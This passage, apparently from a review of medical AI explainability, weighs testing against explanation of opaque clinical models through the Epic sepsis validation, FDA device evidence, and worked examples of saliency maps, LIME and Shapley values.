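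Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, reasoning that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return. A series of trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. More of them developed cancer and more died than in the comparison group, and the organisers stopped the trial early.

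London interprets the pneumonia study differently from Caruana, arguing that the asthma rule correctly predicted deaths under the usual care and would be dangerous only if used for a different decision. London recommends stating exactly what a model is for, testing it on that task and discouraging other uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Both warn that people may mistake a readable model's correlations for causes.

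This is a fair account of the asthma problem, but someone has to notice that the forecast doesn't match the decision, and in the 1990s that required a readable model. A trial in which hospitals sent home patients with low risk scores would also have exposed the problem, but asthmatic patients might have died as a result.

Supporters of this view also point out that doctors can't always explain their own judgments. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is about to deteriorate without being able to say which signs prompted the concern, and a reason offered afterwards may not be the real one. Supporters value explainability only where it improves performance or trust, and they think researchers would do better to work on methods for testing systems that nobody can explain. Software is at least easier to test than doctors are, because anyone with access can run a model on thousands of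 old cases and count the errors.

### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory, computational reliabilism, of why it can be rational to trust an opaque system. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy outputs most of the time. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor can't follow the calculation, but can have good reasons to think dose-AI is usually right.

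Those reasons come from outside the system, and Durán and Jongsma adopt four kinds from earlier work on computer simulations. In verification and validation, developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data. Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects the real problem or only how developers built the model. The other two are the system's record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. For dose-AI, a hospital might compare the system's doses with published cases, change a patient's weight by a kilogram to see if the dose jumps, look at results from other hospitals, and ask its own cancer specialists to review a sample.

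Durán and Jongsma also argue against trying to make an opaque system transparent with a second program that describes it, because someone would then have to show that the second program was right. This argument is weaker against a model like Caruana's, which people can read directly.

Being justified in believing a system's output does not settle how to act on it. If a reliable system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, for safety. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on an output, and that doctors must stay involved. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of this argument compelling but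 still saw reasons to fear such systems.

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), a reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma add that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. This is hard because if dose-AI is right 98% of the time and recommends a surprisingly high dose, the doctor knows its overall record but not whether this recommendation is among the 2% that are wrong. In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) doubts that giving doctors the final say will make much difference in practice, partly because people tend to assume the computer is right. Stier presents this as a warning about one possible future and offers no data to support it.

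In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar position for more practical reasons. People want explanations because they hope to gain trust, catch bias and avoid errors. Ghassemi and colleagues think thorough validation, including external validation, is a more direct way to achieve these goals. They would not require models to be explainable before clinics use them.

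How much testing is enough may depend on what could go wrong. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu propose that hospitals judge opaque tools by "implementation risk". A hospital would first ask whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the tool, then whether it can be introduced safely and fairly in that setting, and then how the likely harms compare with the benefits. A minimal-risk tool could go into ordinary use with some monitoring, while a high-risk one would count as an experiment and need ethics committee approval, close human oversight and rigorous clinical evidence. Their main example is a language model that talks patients through an operation before they consent to it.

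The method calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty of both estimates, where uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence. If a harm has a 2% probability and a severity of 10 on the hospital's scale, the risk is 0.2 with full confidence and 0.4 with a confidence of one half. Weak evidence therefore raises a tool's risk score, which seems right. But the method uses the same formula for benefits, so taken literally it would also double the score for a benefit when confidence drops to one half. A hospital using the method would need to correct for that.

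London wants developers to test a model on several sets of patients and then compare it with usual care in a forward-looking trial before doctors rely on it. Allen and colleagues ask for less evidence at the start and would compensate with supervision. They would let a hospital begin with a plausible case, sometimes based on evidence from outside medicine.

### How far a model resembles a drug

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the reasoning of London and of Durán and Jongsma a consistency argument. The argument is that doctors who accept a drug because of its trial results, without knowing its mechanism, should also accept a model because of its test results, without knowing how it works.

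Critics reply that a model's behaviour is less constant than a drug. Every patient on lithium swallows the same compound, but a model's output depends on its input, which varies with the camera, the scanner and the habits of the staff who enter the data. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs in a poorly lit Thai hospital. According to the same critic, a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city, while drug trial results are often said to carry over to ordinary practice.

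London's side can answer that drug trials don't assume everyone responds alike. Patients differ in their genes, their kidneys and the other medicines they take, so the same drug can help one and harm another. A drug trial measures results across this variety, and a trial of a model can do the same across varied images. In both cases the researchers count how many patients got better, and the count is valid whether or not anyone knows why. The problem with the Thai photographs was also visible in the model's results, and nobody had to inspect its weights to see it.

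The case for relying on tested performance is strong for the patients in the trial but weaker for everyone else. Chemistry gives drug makers a reason to expect that a tablet will act much the same in another city, and doctors know from long experience that poor kidney function, for example, can call for a lower dose. They have no comparable knowledge of which changes in an image will cause a neural network to make errors. A hospital that relies on tested performance therefore has to test a model more often than it would a drug, and on its own patients. It also has to retest after each update, because the new version may behave differently from the one in the trial.

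Another critic in the review objects that doctors know their own reasons for prescribing lithium. They can decide against it for a patient whose age or ethnic group hardly featured in the trials, but they don't know what an opaque model took into account. A developer can easily solve part of this problem by publishing who was in the test group, without revealing anything about the model. The doctor could then treat an elderly patient's result with caution if the developer had tested few elderly people. But the doctor still wouldn't know whether the model had given any weight to the patient's age.

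### What a clean test result proves

A test of moderate size is quite informative about average performance. If a model detects 270 of 300 ill patients, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 86% to 93%. The same test is less informative about rare failures.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 randomly chosen patients and finds no failures at all. This does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, each patient would have a 99% chance of a correct result, and the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A rate much above 1% would therefore be hard to reconcile with the test, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For any number of cases n without a failure, the bound p is the solution of:

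(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

When n is large, p is close to 3 divided by n.

| Cases tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1% bound on the failure rate may be good enough for a tool that sorts referral letters, but a system that reads 100,000 scans a year could still fail on up to 1,000 of them. One failure among the 300 patients would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

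The first two rows of the table matter because a test of 300 people may include only a few who are ill or who belong to a particular group. If 5% have the disease, only 15 are ill, and a model that detects all 15 could still be missing up to 18% of cases. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 300 includes about six of its members. Six correct results are compatible with a failure rate of 39% in that group. To include 300 of its members, the developer would need about 15,000 patients (300 ÷ 0.02).

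A developer who knows which group to worry about can test fewer people by recruiting from that group directly. For example, a study of 300 people with a rare skin type could provide as much information about them as a random sample of 15,000 people. Targeted recruitment does not help with a group that nobody has thought of, such as patients scanned on one faulty machine.

All these figures are valid only if the test patients are a random sample of the patients doctors will use the model on, and if someone can recognise a failure when it happens. If the test took place in a university hospital, the 1% bound does not apply to a rural clinic, however many patients took part.

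### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known demonstration of what outside testing can do involves a sepsis model from Epic, an American company that supplies many hospitals with electronic records. The model repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis during a hospital stay and could alert staff when the score was high. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it. Epic treated the model's details as proprietary and had published little about how well it worked, although the company's own documents reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

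In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, so about 88% of the flagged stays were false positives. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, which gave it a sensitivity of 33%.

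The Michigan researchers found all this from the model's scores and the patients' records, without inspecting the model's inner workings, as we would expect from London's argument. But hospitals had already been using the model for years, and when a company publishes neither its methods nor its full results, it is hard for anyone to know that a test is urgent.

Inspection might have helped here as well. Epic's model was a form of logistic regression rather than a neural network, so an expert with the formula could have read it. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. Anyone who saw those orders among the inputs could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or just picking up on doctors' suspicions. A later Michigan study tested this by counting only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a standard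 test for suspected sepsis. On those scores, the model did little better than chance.

In 2022 Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore do not describe the newer version. Local training may make the model more accurate, but it also means that hospitals could be running different models under the same name, so good results at one hospital would be weak evidence about another.

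### Whether anyone does the testing

An argument for relying on tests is only as good as the tests developers carry out. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. They found that 505 had a clinical performance study, which evaluates a device in a clinical setting. Another 218 had none, and the information was missing for 180.

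Ren and colleagues also looked at which devices manufacturers later recalled. The last column below gives their estimate of the chance that a typical device with no earlier safety reports would be recalled within a year, after adjusting for differences such as medical field. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which probably contain the true figure if the statistical model is right.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year |
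|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one in the raw figures, but their risk was only about a third higher in the adjusted estimates, and the ranges overlap almost completely. One likely reason is that other features matter more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were purely software.

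A device is also recalled only if somebody notices a problem, so a poorly tested device whose errors go undetected counts as a success in these figures. The cohort is therefore weak evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls, but much better evidence that the studies are often absent, since 398 of the 903 devices had either no study or no information about one.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public decision summaries, which set out the scientific evidence behind each decision, for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Nearly half did not state the study design, and more than half did not give a sample size. Only 24% reported sensitivity and 22% specificity. Just 31 summaries, or 4.5%, described the demographic make-up of the people in the study, so doctors could rarely find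 out whether a device had worked on patients like theirs.

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 participants, and the middle half of the studies had between 135 and 700. A device that made no errors in a test of 300 people would have an upper bound of about 1% on its error rate, and real devices do make errors. Of the 368 devices with a stated study design, six had a randomised trial, the usual standard for drugs. Three of the 691 summaries reported patient outcomes such as survival.

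A manufacturer may have done a study that the summary leaves out. Lin and colleagues found published research on 39% of the devices. They also found that 28% of devices cleared since 2021 had test data online, up from under 2% of earlier ones. But the share reporting the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

The legal route to market explains much of this. Of the 691 devices, 668 went through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The procedure does not require independent clinical evidence for each new device, and the older device may have had little testing. A new drug could not normally reach patients this way. People who defend opaque models by comparing them with drugs are therefore asking for much more evidence than the FDA usually requires of AI devices. The comparison offers little support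 for devices that have not had trials like those required for drugs.

### Testing devices that generate text

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to test than a system that gives a score. If a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, researchers can later compare the estimate with whether the patient developed it. A system that answers patients' questions can receive almost any input, and a question may have several good answers and many subtly bad ones. Many of these systems also vary their answers randomly, so asking each question once may miss an error that appears on one attempt in fifty.

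In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, an approach close to that of Allen and colleagues. A tool that gives patients general information would rank low on independence, and one that can start a clinical order by itself would rank high. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

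The FDA is also considering whether some generative devices should have to show competence in the clinical tasks they are meant for, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). This would test performance unusually directly, much as medical schools examine their students. But a new doctor who passes an exam then works for years under senior colleagues, who see how the doctor handles many cases the exam left out. A device that passed could be in use at hundreds of hospitals within weeks, so monitoring after sale would have to replace that supervision. An exam of 300 questions would also have the same 1% limit as any other test of 300 cases, and developers might train their systems on similar questions.

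The proposals drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. When Reuter (2026) surveyed the responses in early November for *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, the FDA had not yet developed its policy.

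## The case for explaining an opaque model afterwards

A hospital that relies on tests may still want a reason for each output, which post hoc explanations are meant to provide. Developers train an opaque model in the usual way, and a separate method then produces an explanation of a particular output. The model stays the same, so the hospital gives up no accuracy. The main doubt is about faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computed.

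### Saliency maps

For medical images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, an overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the model's output, according to some method. The simplest method uses gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's score would change if one input changed very slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define this kind of map as:

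E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the score for one diagnosis. A greyscale image has one gradient for each pixel, and software colours the pixels where the gradients are largest.

The small infection network described earlier has only two gradients, one for temperature and one for white-cell count. When both measurements are clearly raised (T = 1 and W = 1), both hidden units are above zero, and the network's score is S = 0.5T + 2W − 1.5. The gradients are therefore 0.5 and 2, so the score is four times as sensitive to white cells as to temperature. For a patient with a fever and a white-cell count of 0.25, unit B is at zero, and the gradients are 2 for temperature and −1 for white cells. A gradient is exact only for small changes around one patient's values.

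Maps of raw gradients tend to look speckled. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, gives smoother ones. It works on convolutional networks, a common type for images, which slide small filters across a picture to look for patterns. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives every grid a weight:

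α<sub>k</sub> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂y/∂A<sub>k</sub>(i, j)

Here y is the score for the diagnosis, A<sub>k</sub>(i, j) is the value in one cell of grid k, and Z is the number of cells. The weight is the average gradient across the grid, so it is positive if more of that pattern would raise the score. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted grids and replaces any negative total with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>A<sub>k</sub>(i, j))

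An invented network with two grids of four cells shows the effect:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 (weight 0.5) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grid 2 (weight −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Saliency map | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two cells on the left light up. The value furthest from zero is the −2 at the top right, where a pattern counts against the diagnosis, but the map leaves it out. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they probably belong to other categories, and because maps that keep them are worse at locating objects. The map would not show a doctor that anything counted against the diagnosis.

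The grids are also coarse. One common network's grid has 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the whole image. If a 10 by 10 grid covered an X-ray showing 35 centimetres of the patient, each cell would be 3.5 centimetres wide, larger than most of the lung nodules a radiologist looks for.

Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image affected a network's output but not how the network used them. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the base of a lung cannot tell from the map whether the network responded to fluid, infection or a tube that another doctor had already inserted.

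### LIME

Someone needs access to the inside of a network to calculate its gradients. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only the outputs and so works with any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that approximates the model around one case:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as words in a note or patches of similar pixels.
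2. Make many variants of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the opaque model on every variant.
4. Give more weight to the variants that are most like the original.
5. Fit a short formula, with one number for each part, to the model's outputs.

The formula is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))<sup>2</sup>

Here z is a variant, f(z) is the opaque model's output, g(z) is the formula's estimate of that output, and π(z) is the variant's weight. In the LIME paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

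We can try this on the small network, using the patient whose temperature and white-cell count are both raised. There are only four variants, which we weight equally to keep the sums simple. The best formula starts at 31.4% and adds 17.7 points for the raised temperature and 37.2 points for the raised white-cell count.

| Variant | Network's output | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither raised | 18% | 31% |
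| Only temperature raised | 62% | 49% |
| Only white cells raised | 82% | 69% |
| Both raised (the patient) | 73% | 86% |

The estimate is wrong by 13 points in every row because a formula that only adds cannot represent how the two measurements interact. The 17.7 points would also mislead a doctor into thinking that the fever made infection more likely in this patient, when the network's output would rise from 73% to 82% without the fever.

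The doctor could at least find out that the formula fits badly, because software can estimate how closely the formula follows the model on the variants and show this to the user, as Ribeiro and colleagues note. They also warn that the choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their brownish tint, removing patches will not reveal the reason. A network that responded to the overall brightness of a scan would pose the same problem.

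### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a model's output among its inputs, in a method called SHAP. Suppose a model gives an average patient a 10% risk of some complication. If it knows only that a patient has feature A, the risk is 30%. With only feature B it is 20%, and with both it is 60%. The two features together add 50 points, but the contribution of each depends on which one the model learns about first:

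| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 30 (from 30% to 60%) |
| B, then A | 40 (from 20% to 60%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so A receives 30 points and B receives 20. For M features, the general formula is:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

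The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in the model's output when i is added to S. Lundberg and Lee show that only this formula satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that the points add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output. Another is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's points can't fall.

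Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because 20 features have more than a million combinations, so software usually works from a sample of them. It also needs a way to represent "not knowing" a feature. A common shortcut is to fill in values from other patients as if all features were independent. This can create impossible patients, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms, and the explanation then depends partly on the model's output for them.

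Even exact Shapley values leave out much of how a model behaves. In the example, A alone adds 20 points, B alone adds 10, and having both adds another 20. A second model, in which A always adds 30 points and B always adds 20, would give the patient with both features the same 60% risk and the same Shapley values. But it would give a patient with only feature A a risk of 40% instead of 30%. A doctor who sees only the explanation for the patient with both features can't tell which model the hospital has.

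### What an approximation can do

Hatherley and colleagues accept that these methods approximate an opaque model and do not reproduce its reasoning, but they argue that doctors can still benefit. One benefit is functional understanding, which means knowing how a system's outputs respond to its inputs without knowing the steps in between. A driver who knows that a car takes longer to stop on ice has this kind of understanding, even without knowing how the brakes work. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They also compare explanations to scientific models, which can be literally false and still help people understand.

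This argument is sound when the explanation leads to correct predictions, which anyone can check. The formula for the small network fails on the fever because it predicts a fall in the output where the output rises. It does better on white cells, correctly predicting that the patient's output would drop without the raised count, but it predicts a drop of 37 points when the actual drop would be 11.

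Hatherley and colleagues also think that explanations can help doctors justify decisions. They would combine these explanations with information about the whole system, such as how its designers tried to avoid bias, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. But that information could justify a decision without any explanation of the individual output, as Durán and Jongsma's theory implies, so it is unclear how much the explanation adds.

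An explanation produced afterwards adds most when a doctor can check what it points to. Suppose a map draws a radiologist's attention to a small shadow that looks like a tumour. The radiologist can justify a biopsy by describing the shadow, whether or not the map was faithful to the model's reasoning. But if SHAP attributes a sepsis warning to a patient's breathing rate, the doctor can check that the rate was high but not that it was the reason for the warning. A footnote in the article describes a similar difficulty. A manager rejects a proposal, saying truthfully that money is short, but the real motive is self-interest. The justification is good, yet it does not help anyone predict what the manager would do if money became available.

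Their last argument is that human experts' explanations can be biased or overconfident, and often fail to match how the experts reached their judgments. Doctors rely on them anyway, so Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect faithfulness, but it does not show that the software's explanations are good enough to use, because other doctors have more ways of checking a doctor's judgment. They can ask what the doctor would have done if the scan had been clear, and notice when the answer does not fit past decisions. A heat map cannot show what the model would have done with a different scan, although somebody can test this by running the model again on an altered one.

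### Whether explanations have to be wrong

Rudin objects that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. This is convincing for an explanation of a whole network, because nobody can summarize millions of weights in a few lines without leaving something out.

The argument is less convincing for a single output. The formula S = 0.5T + 2W − 1.5 gives exactly the small network's score for the patient with both measurements raised, and for every other patient whose measurements keep both hidden units above zero. It can't replace the network, because it gives the wrong score for a patient with a fever and a normal white-cell count. An explanation can therefore be completely faithful for some patients without being a copy of the model. But in a large network, such a formula may be exact only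 in a tiny region of inputs.

Rudin also argues that if an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That depends on whether anyone can tell which cases are in the 10%. Often they can, by running both on the same patient and comparing the results. If the network gives 73% and the formula 86%, the software can display the difference or withhold the explanation. Doctors already work with known errors, such as the margin of error on a laboratory result.

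An unknown error in an explanation is more serious, and it can remain even when the explanation's outputs match the original model's. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that uses race can closely match the scores of a system that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may be such a system. Comparing outputs would not show whether it is, because the two models could agree on nearly everyone for different reasons.

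In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that post hoc explanations are not necessarily the actual reasons for a model's output, or causally related to those reasons. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because the explanations leave people with the false impression that they understand the model better. They add that changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, which would make any doctor doubt the system.

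The claim about causes is too sweeping. LIME changes the input and records the model's output, so each recorded output is a real effect of that change. Mistakes arise afterwards, when the method reduces those effects to one number per feature or when a reader assumes that knowing which parts of the input mattered explains why they mattered. The criticism fits the fever example in the small network very well. A doctor told that fever added 17.7 points would feel better informed but would be wrong about what the network does without fever.

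Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use approximations to form hypotheses and then test them. They mainly object to the idea that regulators should require explanations before a device goes on sale. They would prefer clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices, and they suggest letting doctors ask for the model's output on altered inputs. This is close to what LIME does automatically, but the doctor chooses a realistic change and sees the model's actual output rather than a formula fitted to it. Hatherley and colleagues could welcome this, since they defend the kind of functional understanding it gives people.

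### Scrambling the network

If an unknown error is the main danger, researchers need ways to measure it. In the best-known attempt, Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a faithful map must depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, from the last layer to the first. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so the maps should have changed completely.

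The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were made random, but those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of it was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and uses no information about any diagnosis. Some other maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, so somebody judging by eye could easily have accepted them, even though their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals.

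In a second test, the team shuffled the labels in the training data so that they no longer had anything to do with the images. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the 2018 test depends on the images. It used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the answer and looked different for a random network. If a picture contains only one object, a map of its edges may look much like a map of the evidence. Failing the 2018 test is therefore a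 reason to suspect a method, but does not prove it useless.

Passing the test proves even less, because a map could change whenever the model's weights change and still describe them poorly.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

Other researchers have compared maps with the areas that radiologists mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to show how well people agreed. The team measured overlap, which is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. They also measured how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the reference outline, called the hit rate.

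Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. According to the July 2022 version of the study, it did 26.6% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on hit rate. Its overlap was 76.2% worse for lung lesions, the largest gap, but better than the radiologists' for two findings. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

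*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, which proposes a rival method, reports worse results for three-dimensional scans. A radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core.

These studies show that a doctor should not use the maps to find the edges of a tumour. They are weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the network, because when a map misses the lesion, either the map or the network may be at fault. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. A network might detect a pacemaker from the wire leading to it, and a map that highlighted the wire would be faithful but count as a miss.

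Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, separate these questions. The authors work at the FDA but were not stating its policy. Their framework for explanations in medical imaging has four criteria, which evaluators apply in this order:

- **Consistency:** whether similar images get similar explanations.
- **Plausibility:** whether the explanation matches what experts would mark.
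- **Fidelity:** whether it matches how the model works, which is what others call faithfulness.
- **Usefulness:** whether it helps doctors do a task better or faster.

They tried the first three on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained a lesion whose exact position they knew. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image altered the heat maps noticeably, but the model's accuracy stayed stable. To test fidelity, they removed the brightest area of the map from the image and ran the model again. The output should have changed if that area had determined it. They also scrambled layers of the network, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. The Ablation CAM method did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity.

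Deletion tests also have a weakness, which Lago and colleagues acknowledge. A mammogram with a piece missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Computer-generated images help because the researchers can produce the same breast with and without a lesion.

The order of the criteria could also cause problems. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlighted this information would score low on plausibility and high on fidelity. It would also be valuable to a developer because it would expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no dependable link to the disease. An evaluator who followed the order strictly might reject the method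 for poor plausibility before measuring its fidelity. The framework sets no pass marks, so manufacturers have to choose and defend their own.

Explanations have exposed shortcuts outside medicine. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about atheism or Christianity, with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism. This is the best kind of evidence for post hoc methods, because the developers could confirm the problem by checking the data, even if the explanation was rough.

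### Warning of errors at a new hospital

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested in November whether a map looks odd when the model is wrong, as a doctor might hope. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both on X-rays of other NIH patients and of patients from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present.

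When a network reported a finding, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site. The team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 90% of the highlighting, the measure is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. An even spread gives 1. They then calculated an AUC for how well this measure separated correct positive findings from wrong ones, and another for the network's confidence, meaning how far its output was above the operating point. The convolutional network had these AUCs with Grad-CAM, where 0.5 is chance:

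| Site | Confidence | Concentration of the map on the chest |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (source of the training data) | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |

Maps for wrong findings were usually just as concentrated on the chest as maps for correct ones. Combining the maps with the confidence scores did not help. The team ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi the convolutional network's combined score was worse than confidence alone. LIME and SHAP did not reliably separate correct findings from wrong ones either.

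In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting findings by their maps gave a slightly higher error rate than keeping them all.

Unfaithful maps do not explain this result, since both networks passed the scrambling test. For the convolutional network, Chapagai and colleagues show that if negative values are kept, the map's cells add up to the network's score, apart from a fixed starting value and a change of scale. The map therefore shows exactly how the score is distributed across the image. It was uninformative because a false alarm, like a correct one, comes from something in the chest that the network treats as strong evidence. So a map can describe the network's last step without error and still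 not show that the network is wrong.

The measure was crude, though, because it recorded whether a map fell on the chest, not whether it fell on the right part. A radiologist might notice a bright patch over healthy lung, but no radiologists took part, so the study cannot show how they would have used the maps. Separate trials with doctors have tested this, with mixed results.

### Reasoning that a language model writes out

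A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences. When asked about a patient with chest pain, it may list the possible causes, rule some out and then give a diagnosis. This is not strictly a post hoc explanation, because the model itself writes the reasoning, usually before the answer. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the answer can also depend on details in the question that are missing from the reasoning.

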